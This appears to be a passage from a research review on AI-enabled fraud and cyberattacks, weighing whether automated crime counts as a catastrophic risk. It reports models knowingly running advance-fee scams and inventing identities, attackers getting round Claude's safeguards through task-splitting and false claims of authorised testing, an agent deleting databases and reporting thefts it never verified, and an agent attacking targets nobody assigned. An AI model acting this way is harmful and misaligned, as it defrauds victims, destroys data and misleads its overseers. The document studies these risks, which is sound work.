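People are not good at spotting fake voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips, almost the same as in a 2021 study, but only 61.3% of those made with commercial voice services that anyone can buy. They recognised 64.1% of real recordings as real, down from 72.7% in the earlier study. People have apparently grown more suspicious of all recordings without getting better at telling real from fake. The players were also listening for fakes, unlike someone answering the phone at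 work.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham et al., 2026) tested 22 listeners on the opening lines of typical scam calls instead of neutral sentences. They were right only 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The clips came from only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so the exact figure means little, but the listeners could not reliably tell synthetic from human. Video is also hard to judge. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers accepted more than a quarter of manipulated clips as real.

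Impersonation has already helped criminals steal large sums. Müller and Choong cite a $25 million theft that used a fake video call, and The News International's *Deepfake fraud goes industrial* reports that a finance officer at a Singapore multinational lost $500,000 in the same way in 2025. A person may still be speaking behind a synthetic face, so automating the fraud also requires a model that decides what to say. Bhatti and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which automated callers obtained sensitive information at substantial rates.

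### Asking for money

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether current models would ask for the money themselves. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, had ten models play the seller in a common marketplace scam. The seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model had 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, from credulous to guarded, and the same model played the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

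The models behaved very differently. Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Muse Spark, a Meta model, stopped to warn the buyer in nearly half of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which made the scam harmless. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got paid in 99 of 120 conversations. When the seller went along with the scam, the guarded buyer paid in 21% of conversations, while the other three buyers paid in 87% to 92%. The guarded buyer asked who the seller was, and some models invented an identity.

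The seller's instructions never used the word "scam" or mentioned that the furniture would not arrive, so a model could mistake the job for an honest one, and many apparently did. In 472 conversations the model recognised a possible scam, and in 133 of these it took the money anyway. Those 133 are better evidence that models will knowingly defraud someone than the 737 are, although a criminal would get paid in either case.

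Mai and colleagues found that models gave little usable help, but they tested older models and asked for criminal plans and materials, many of them obviously suspicious. Squire asked for a few ordinary-looking messages to a buyer. Most of the deception lay in what happened after the conversation, which a model has no access to.

Squire intended to measure whether models are willing to run a scam, not how persuasive they are. The buyers had instructions to want the furniture and to pay once the seller met certain conditions, and they knew they were in a simulation, so the 61% does not predict how many people would pay.

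### Collecting the money

Fraudsters can collect money more easily than hackers because the victim makes the payment, so the password, device and other details that a bank checks all look normal, as *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains. Victims are also less likely to get their money back. The paper cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that own Zelle, an American payment service. In 2023, these banks reimbursed victims of such scams 12% of the time, compared with 38% for customers whose accounts someone else had used.

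None of these experiments tested whether AI could collect the money and move it out of reach. Squire left out the marketplace listing and the payment accounts, which a real scammer would have to set up and keep open. In the compounds, senior staff run the fake investment sites and the laundering. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this work and the final persuasion were too important to leave to AI, because one mistake could waste weeks of effort. The researchers expect people to keep handling the last stage even if agents take over the earlier ones. This makes economic sense because a specialist needs only a short time with each victim and may get hundreds of thousands of dollars.

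Gangs have less and less financial reason to use people instead of AI in the earlier stages. Four of the models in Squire's test cost less than half a cent per payment, for conversations of a few messages. If costs rose in proportion, a conversation a thousand times as long would cost about $5. Trafficked workers need food, housing and guards, and police can easily find the compounds that hold them. Former prosecutor Erin West told Greenberg that with AI, gangs could run the same scams from a two-bedroom apartment.

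### Why the experiments cannot measure losses

Researchers can't defraud people to measure how many would lose their savings, so they measure something harmless instead, such as whether people click a link or install an app. Some studies are further removed from a loss because they don't observe what people do. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people how they would respond to a phishing email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious emails seemed, because testing the emails on the people they targeted would have raised serious ethical concerns.

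The results can't be combined either. Multiplying the 10% who clicked on an AI's email by the 46% who installed an app at an AI's request gives 4.6%, but this number is meaningless because the first group were employees who received an unexpected email and the second were volunteers who had agreed to a week of conversation. The profit formula requires the share of all targets who pay and how much the criminal keeps from each. To measure these, researchers would have to follow the same people from the first message to the last payment.

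Real scams are hard to follow because they last so long. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that uses a language model to pose as a victim and keep real scammers talking. Researchers can use it to study scammers' tactics on a large scale, but not to measure how much money victims lose, because the victims are fictional.

Even a reliable count of the money stolen with AI would not show how much AI had added to the losses. If the Myanmar division replaced its about 260 conversation workers with AI agents and defrauded the same number of people, AI would have been used in every theft, but the victims would have lost no more than before.

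## How much of a cyberattack can AI carry out without a person?

To extort money from a company, a hacker has to choose it, break into its network, find something valuable, steal or lock it, and collect the payment. An AI agent is better suited to the middle stages than to a confidence fraud, because each step produces a quicker and clearer result. Since mid-2025, Anthropic and two security companies have described five operations that people started but in which AI did much of this work.

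| Case | Who chose the victims? | Who made the main decisions? | Who would have received money? | What did the victims lose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data extortion, reported August 2025 | A hacker | The hacker and the AI | The hacker | Records from at least 17 organisations |
| Espionage, reported November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored hackers | The hackers, at a few approval points | Nobody | Data from a handful of about 30 targets |
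| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | A hacker | The hacker, with plans from the AI | Unclear | About 150 gigabytes of government data |
| JadePuffer, reported July 2026 | A person | The AI, once started | Possibly a stranger | 1,342 configuration items and several databases |
| About 50 organisations, reported September 2026 | A group of hackers, with additions by the AI | The hackers, though the AI ran long projects alone | Nobody | Student and citizen records |

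### From directing an attack to approving it

The hacker in the first case used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies, and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency (The Japan Times, 2025). Claude made some of the decisions in the attack. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), it chose which data to take, read the victims' financial records to work out a suitable ransom, and wrote the ransom notes.

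Anthropic has described this case in two ways. Jacob Klein, who heads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge at the time that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted by OODA Loop. Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both can be true, because an AI can carry out every stage while a person tells it what to do next, but only the first description sounds like automated crime. By November, the company also had a newer case, which looked more novel when the earlier one was described the second way.

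In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. They built software that split each intrusion into small tasks and passed these to several copies of Claude. The software also tracked progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next, so the plan of attack was partly in ordinary software. Each task looked harmless on its own, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms testing defences.

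Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of what to take. In a shorter post, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, so it doesn't show who was in charge. At its busiest the AI made several requests a second, while a hacker could approve a break-in with a single request. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. The person accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time in these examples but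 still made the decisions to break in and steal the data.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. These mistakes reduced the labour the AI saved them, and Anthropic considered them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Carlini and colleagues, however, had argued that a model's mistakes matter less in crime than in most work.

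In the third case, a single hacker, who has not been publicly identified, attacked Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found records of the hacker's conversations with Claude and reported the theft in February 2026. It said the stolen files included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The size of the theft is Gambit's estimate, and some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a breach. The hacker presented the work as an authorised search for flaws and persisted when Claude objected. Claude then found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and recommended which systems to attack next. A hacker who acts on such recommendations is still directing the attack, so at least part of this case was AI-assisted rather than delegated.

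### JadePuffer

Sysdig, a cloud security company, made a much stronger claim on 1 July 2026. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, described what the company judged to be the first ransomware operation that a language model had run from beginning to end. JadePuffer is the company's name for the attacker.

The agent first got into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It used a flaw that Langflow had fixed in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*. It collected passwords and access keys there and looked for other systems it could reach. The agent then logged in to its real target, a separate database server, as an administrator and took over a service that stored settings for other programs. It encrypted all 1,342 of these settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom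 note. It then deleted whole databases. The agent sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code during the operation.

Sysdig's best evidence that nobody was typing is how quickly the agent recovered from a failed login. The agent had created an administrator account but couldn't log in to it. Thirty-one seconds later, it sent 15 lines of code that removed the broken account and made a new one by a different method, which worked. An ordinary script can retry a step only in ways its author foresaw, and a person would normally need longer to find the fault and write a fix. The agent's code also contained comments explaining why some databases were worth deleting, and the agent acted on plain-language text it found during the attack.

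The comments alone are weak evidence, because a person could have pasted in code from a chatbot. Pasting is a much weaker explanation for the speed of the corrections, especially since similar corrections recurred throughout the attack. But a fast correction shows only that a model chose that step, not what the operator had told the agent beforehand. Clark acknowledged that Sysdig had seen neither the agent's instructions nor its configuration.

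Reports of the attack described it as a crime committed without people. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, wrote that the agent had worked with "no human at the keyboard". The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, made the stronger claim that the agent had acted "without human intervention".

Clark said in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also had a database administrator's password that it had not found in the victim's systems. CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, but Clark's written report listed its origin as unknown.

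"No human at the keyboard" is compatible with all this if it refers only to the hours of the attack, in which case JadePuffer counts as delegated crime. The password weakens the claim more than the servers do. The agent could use it to log in to the database that mattered, so the case is weak evidence that the agent could have broken in unaided. Still, Sysdig also recorded the agent using old, well-known weaknesses in the settings service, and it might have found another way in.

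The attack failed as a way of making money. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and neither saved nor sent it, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the settings. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note matches a standard example in developers' documentation. Clark suggested that either the model had reproduced the example from its training data or the operator controlled that address and had supplied it. The address has received about 46 bitcoin, and its owner moves every deposit on immediately, but this doesn't reveal who the owner is.

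If the model did copy the example, any ransom would have gone to a stranger, and the criminal's net take per victim (v in the profit formula) would have been zero even if every victim paid. The victim's data was gone either way. An agent can destroy a database without a working key or payment address, so unreliable agents may be able to do serious damage well before they can run a profitable business.

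The claim of data theft also comes only from the agent, which wrote in a code comment that it had copied the databases to another server before deleting them. Sysdig could not verify this, and *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) later reported that neither attack had left evidence of stolen data. Agents in the espionage campaign had reported successes that weren't real, so a comment like this is a poor basis for estimating losses.

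The second attack came after the first report, and Clark described it on 20 July. The operator returned with a purpose-built ransomware program that targeted files including those in which companies store trained AI models. This time the program protected its key so that the operator could unlock the files after payment. The ransom note gave the same contact address as before. When the agent's first attempt to deliver the program failed, it wrote and revised six scripts in five minutes and 24 seconds until one got around the obstacle. Clark thought the operator had invested in tools to reuse. If so, the earlier mistake with the key is a poor guide to later attacks.

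Some details suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy for observing attackers, although Sysdig doesn't say so. The operator was able to return through the same vulnerability in the same server after Sysdig had published its findings, and Clark's first report mentions "planted" text and a stolen file captured "inside the jail". If the server was a decoy, the second attack may have destroyed nothing of value. The first attack's main victim was a different machine, and Sysdig's account of what happened there comes from the commands it captured. The Hacker News (2026) noted that Sysdig's follow-up disclosed no further victims.

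### Agents that work while their owners are away

The fifth case had more victims than JadePuffer and more people behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha, that targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates at a school of computing and communications. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

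The group built the system, and a lead agent divided the work among many others. The agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions so they could resume an operation where they had left off. Scouting agents started from areas the group had specified and added new targets from what they found. Others searched security products around the clock for unknown flaws, and in one month they found more than a dozen possible ones in network equipment. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account on criminal forums of anyone doing this.

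The hackers became more involved during break-ins. They mostly spent their time developing the system, reading its output and taking part in intrusions, where an AI assistant helped them move through the victim's network. They took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company and names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. They also reached a retailer's live systems and showed that they could alter them. Anthropic classified the operation as espionage and described no attempt to extort money.

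Other hackers in the same report delegated more of the theft itself to AI. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and collected login tokens, which give access to an account without a password, for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Some affiliates also used stolen access keys to run their agents on victims' AI accounts. This removes most of the computing cost from c, the cost per target in the profit formula. Across the hacking cases in the report, Anthropic found that people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

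### How far to trust the companies' reports

Anthropic and Sysdig have different evidence about attacks. Anthropic has the hackers' conversations with Claude, so it knows a good deal about what they asked for and what the model did, but it can't see their use of other companies' models and has little direct knowledge of victims' losses. Sysdig recorded commands arriving at a server but didn't have the conversation behind them, so it inferred from the commands that no one was directing the agent.

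Both companies also have something to sell. The Decoder pointed out that Sysdig's products detect attacks like JadePuffer, and that no victim, police force or other security company had confirmed its account. Brandefense (2026), another security company, still described the case as a single vendor's report in October. Expel, a competitor, was calmer in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), emphasising that a person still directed the AI. Anthropic's interests are more mixed, because a report on misuse advertises its model's abilities and how closely it watches for criminals, but also reveals that people got around its safeguards.

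Outsiders could do little to check the November 2025 report, which named no victims and listed none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other investigators could search for. The September 2026 report provides such traces for several cases. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are unlikely to be typical. A better sample of ordinary misuse is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. The company concluded that orchestration now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill did. That conclusion is consistent with the individual cases, but Anthropic is the source for both.

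Police and government agencies have begun to supply evidence too. In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about Artex, an open-source program that connects almost any language model to hacking tools. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some attackers using it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a network. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks, mostly using Artex, on more than 90 organisations. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike on an espionage group that used Artex against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine. If nine is close to the full number, the group breached fewer than one in twenty of its targets, which may be enough when each attempt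 takes little effort.

The FBI's evidence supports the claim that AI enables fast attacks on many targets at once, but not the claim that it carries them out without people. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the bureau warned about this class of tools in a further notice on 5 December, but observed that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs.

### What controlled tests show

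Researchers can test how much of an attack an AI can carry out alone by building a network, giving an agent a goal, and recording what it does without help. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network.

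AISI's newest result, from 1 December, concerns a much harder range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated research company with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agent started without a password and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

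OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range, a cybersecurity simulation, in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 75%, but the gap between the old and new models is far too large to be luck. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agents formed theories about how the defences worked, tested those theories, and built or repaired their own tools.

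The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A configuration mistake let the agents reach protected internal systems without breaking through the outer ones, so the test provides little evidence about the first break-in. No security team was watching or responding. AISI had switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons and disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported.

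JadePuffer exploited old vulnerabilities in neglected systems, while the Astra models found their own way through maintained ones. But the test left out the work that people did for JadePuffer, such as choosing a victim and renting servers, and the agents didn't have to collect a ransom. The technical stages alone now cost a tiny fraction of what criminals demand. Suppose an attempt on a real company cost $168 and a gang kept $75,000, the lowest demand in the August 2025 case, from each company that paid. Ignoring fixed costs, the gang would break even if about one company in 450 paid. The real cost would be higher, because a gang also has to get past safeguards, find an initial way in and avoid detection.

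AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, those two rates would multiply task length by nearly three and nearly six, respectively. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that its own evaluations had shown a doubling in six months.

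These rates are uncertain because the tests have become too easy. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, because success rates without the limit were too high to calculate a task length. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit.

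The criminal cases all began with a person choosing whom to attack. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes that agents told only to complete a security test have also attacked real outside targets that nobody had assigned.

Open-weight models partly determine how soon criminals can use abilities like those in the December test, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. Users can also remove the safeguards that AISI had to have disabled. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027.

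## Why is it proposed as a catastrophic harm?

The argument for treating automated crime as a catastrophic harm, alongside biological weapons, rests on four claims: AI will let far more people commit serious crimes, copies of one agent can strike many targets at once, attacks will move too fast for people to respond, and the threat of arrest will matter less when hardly anyone takes part. Each claim could be true without the others. An agent that can take over a company's network for $168 would be useful to criminals, but a low-cost break-in is not catastrophic in itself. A large loss alone would not set automated crime apart either, because conventional attacks have already caused several large losses.

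### What conventional crime has already cost

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, and that WannaCry, another worm from that year, did about $1 billion. Such figures are imprecise. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives $10 billion as the high-end estimate for WannaCry, although the two reports share two authors and both come from GovAI, an AI policy research group.

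In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. That autumn, an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. Proxyrack (2026), which sells internet proxies, cites industry reports of damage in the billions of dollars, and Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), most of it from lost production at the carmaker and its suppliers. As far as anyone has reported, people ran both attacks.

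Ordinary fraud causes much larger total losses. People reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up 26% from the year before, and fraud accounted for 85% of it, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The total came from 1,008,597 complaints, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Investment scams were the largest category, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, which includes false invoices, cost $3 billion, according to the FBI's list.

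For the first time, the FBI also separately counted complaints that mentioned AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported more than 22,000 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of total losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. But $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, where the average loss was about $118,000 with or without AI, so the mix of crimes may explain the difference.

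The bureau thought its AI figure could be too low. A victim who never learned that a chatbot wrote the messages would not mention AI. But someone who lost money in a fake fund that promised AI trading might mention it even if the criminals didn't use AI. The figure also does not separate AI-assisted crime from crime delegated to AI, so it isn't an estimate of automated crime.

### More people able to attack

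The number of serious attacks depends on how many people are willing to carry one out (W), what share of them are able to (a), and how many attacks each can run (k):

attacks = W × a × k

AI can raise a by supplying skill and k by supplying labour. The history of worms suggests that a matters a great deal. Halstead and Righetti describe how, between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the major recent attacks. Individuals probably lost the ability to cause this sort of trouble, as there is no reason to think they lost interest in it.

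Halstead and Righetti identified one main obstacle, which they call an "elite exploit". This is a way of breaking into widely used software that gives the attacker a high level of control and spreads without any user clicking on anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked several that the US National Security Agency had developed. WannaCry and NotPetya used them within two months.

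To estimate what would happen if AI removed the obstacle, the GovAI researchers surveyed security experts and people with strong forecasting records, 17 to 21 in each round. They asked respondents to suppose that publicly downloadable AI models with no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

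The sample was small, and the respondents had read a draft of the researchers' report, which may have made their answers more similar. They still disagreed strongly about how willing states were to launch such attacks (W in the formula) and how capable mid-level hackers were (a). So the survey gives a reasonable idea of the order of magnitude, but not much more.

Criminal markets that sell tools and expertise had already been raising a for years. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) reports that this trade also changed what criminals were willing to do. Gangs had generally avoided crimes that led directly to death or injury, because such crimes attract the police, but attacks that shut down vital services such as hospitals have become common.

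AI therefore loosens a limit that was already weakening, but it does not obviously make more people willing to commit crimes. Undirected crime is the exception, since it needs no willing criminal. The claim is also much stronger for destruction than for theft, because someone who wants to wipe computers doesn't have to cash out as a thief does.

### Many targets at once

NotPetya and WannaCry both spread through the same flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had published a fix in March 2017, before either attack, but many organisations had not installed it. A conventional worm can therefore already hit many targets through one weakness. AI might enable a worm that does not depend on any particular weakness.

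Researchers at the University of Toronto, led by Nicolas Papernot, built a prototype AI worm. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) reported that it spread across a test network with no human intervention, and that the team thought such a worm could target any known flaw. Installing one fix stops an ordinary worm on that computer, but Scientific American explained that this kind can learn, so it could look for another weakness the owner had neglected.

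The prototype ran only in an isolated virtual environment, and a known flaw cannot be used against a machine whose owner has fixed it. An AI worm also has to run its model somewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that malware that relies on an outside AI service stops working when the provider suspends the account, and that capable models were too large to travel inside the malware. The report's evidence ended in December 2025. Since then, some hackers have run agents on their victims' own AI accounts, which gets around part of the problem.

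Copies of one agent also tend to fail together. If a thousand of them exploit the same gap in a bank's identity checks, the bank can stop them all by closing that gap. Having many identical copies can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on how much damage the copies do before anyone notices.

### Faster than people can respond

WannaCry, a worm without AI, did perhaps $1 billion of damage in the about seven hours it spread before an accidental "kill switch" in its code halted it. People were already too slow for an attack like that. The kill switch worked because WannaCry could not change its behaviour, but an agent that corrects itself as quickly as JadePuffer did might respond to a countermeasure by trying something else. Defenders would then have to stop it repeatedly, and they would need software to do much of that work.

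In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. Rapid change in cyber risk is a different problem from the speed of a single attack. A company can automate its response to an attack that takes minutes, but it may need years to replace old equipment that nobody can secure.

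Speed matters less in a long confidence fraud, which can proceed only as fast as the victim's trust grows. It matters more once the victim has paid, because a bank has to stop the transfer before the money is moved elsewhere.

### Fewer people to arrest

A large criminal operation is hard to keep secret. Suppose each participant had an independent 1% chance of leading the police to the organiser. With 300 staff, like the scam division in Myanmar, the organiser would have about a 5% chance of staying hidden. With five accomplices and many AI agents, that chance would be about 95%. Staff can also refuse an order or go to the police, and a criminal who uses agents has fewer people who might do so.

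The numbers are invented, and they depend on the assumption that criminals face punishment once the police identify them, which often isn't true. Scam compounds employ hundreds of people in buildings that are easy to find, and North Korea will not hand over its hackers. Halstead and Righetti also attribute the decline of the amateur worm to better security, which suggests that fear of prison was not what had held hackers back.

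Agents also create new evidence, such as the hackers' conversations with Claude, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own machines leaves no such record with a developer. The deterrence claim is therefore plausible for a small group using open models, but nobody has measured the effect. Undirected crime has no criminal to deter, so the threat of punishment can only influence the companies that build or use the agent.

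### One disaster or millions of frauds

Harm can reach a catastrophic total through a single event, such as a worm, or through a very large number of separate frauds and break-ins, none of which would make the news.

Halstead and Righetti estimated that worse versions of the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have done around $100 billion of damage. WannaCry would have been worse without its kill switch, and NotPetya if its makers had not tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. These are modest changes to real attacks, so a single attack of this kind is the best-supported route to a loss far above $1 billion.

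Mass casualties would require a much larger increase in the scale of attacks. In a July 2026 report on attacks on the American power grid, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe judged that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to be catastrophic. That is ten thousand times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid, which was comparable to 70,000 people losing power for a day.

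It takes fewer small frauds to reach $1 billion than the published average loss suggests. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) gave the average loss in the FBI's 2024 figures as $19,372. That is roughly the $16.6 billion total divided by all of the nearly 860,000 complaints, but only about 256,000 of them involved an actual loss, and the average among those was about $65,000.

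| Average loss | Victims needed to reach $1 billion |
| --- | --- |
| $400, as in the invented invoice scheme | 2,500,000 |
| $65,000, complaints with a loss, 2024 | about 15,400 |
| $118,000, investment-scam complaints, 2025 | about 8,500 |

People are probably more likely to report large losses than small ones, so the last two rows understate how many victims a typical scam would need. Even so, $1 billion over a year is a small part of existing crime. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. They then made their own estimate of about $500 billion a year, using a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending. In that estimate, individuals lost $200 billion, businesses lost or spent on recovery another $200 billion, and additional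 defence cost $100 billion.

On that estimate, AI would add $1 billion a year if it increased cybercrime by 0.2%. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, the level at which some companies' safety policies call for extra precautions. Nobody could detect the smaller increase, because the estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI total alone rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025, for an unknown mix of reasons.

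This makes a yearly total a poor test of catastrophe. Cryptocurrency and cheap international phone calls have surely each added more than 0.2% to fraud, and few people would call either a catastrophe. The laws in California and New York avoid the problem by counting only losses from a single incident. Lukosiute and colleagues saw a drawback to that approach, since most of the harm from cybercrime comes from many ordinary incidents. They thought a large enough rise in such incidents could overwhelm defenders and erode trust in digital systems, and they noted that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers may cover many small attacks as well as one large one.

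### Who makes the case

Over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries, contributed to the report that Bengio chaired. It supports a conditional form of the first claim, that fully automated attacks would remove the bottleneck of human involvement and could let attackers operate at much greater scale. But it found that AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks was uncertain, and that there was too little data on AI-enabled fraud and extortion to assess the risk. It also found no reports of attacks that AI carried out from beginning to end. The JadePuffer attack has since weakened that last finding, although a person set it up. The report states that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, so the report is not an endorsement of the catastrophic label.

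In June 2026, researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk identified cybercrime as perhaps the most immediate risk from advanced AI, according to Anadolu Agency, because AI makes sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to many more people. They also warned that autonomous agents could leave people fewer chances to intervene. They called for more safety testing and international cooperation rather than a halt to AI development. "Most immediate" refers to timing, so the claim does not establish that the harm would be catastrophic.

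A third study, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Stephen Casper and colleagues in October 2026, works backwards from a major cyber, biological or chemical attack to consider how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. These predictions are a real improvement on general warnings, but they are hard to test until an attack has happened, and they give little indication of how likely one is. The study is also about terrorism, where people want the destruction, so it is more relevant to delegated attacks than to fraud or undirected crime.

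Casper also belonged to the writing group for Bengio's report, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

### The case against the label

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broadest opposing argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because people and institutions adapted slowly. On misuse, they argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing. They would therefore put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and web browsers, and they expect defenders to use AI too. Both contributed to Bengio's report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer, so one can accept much of the same evidence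 without considering the danger exceptional.

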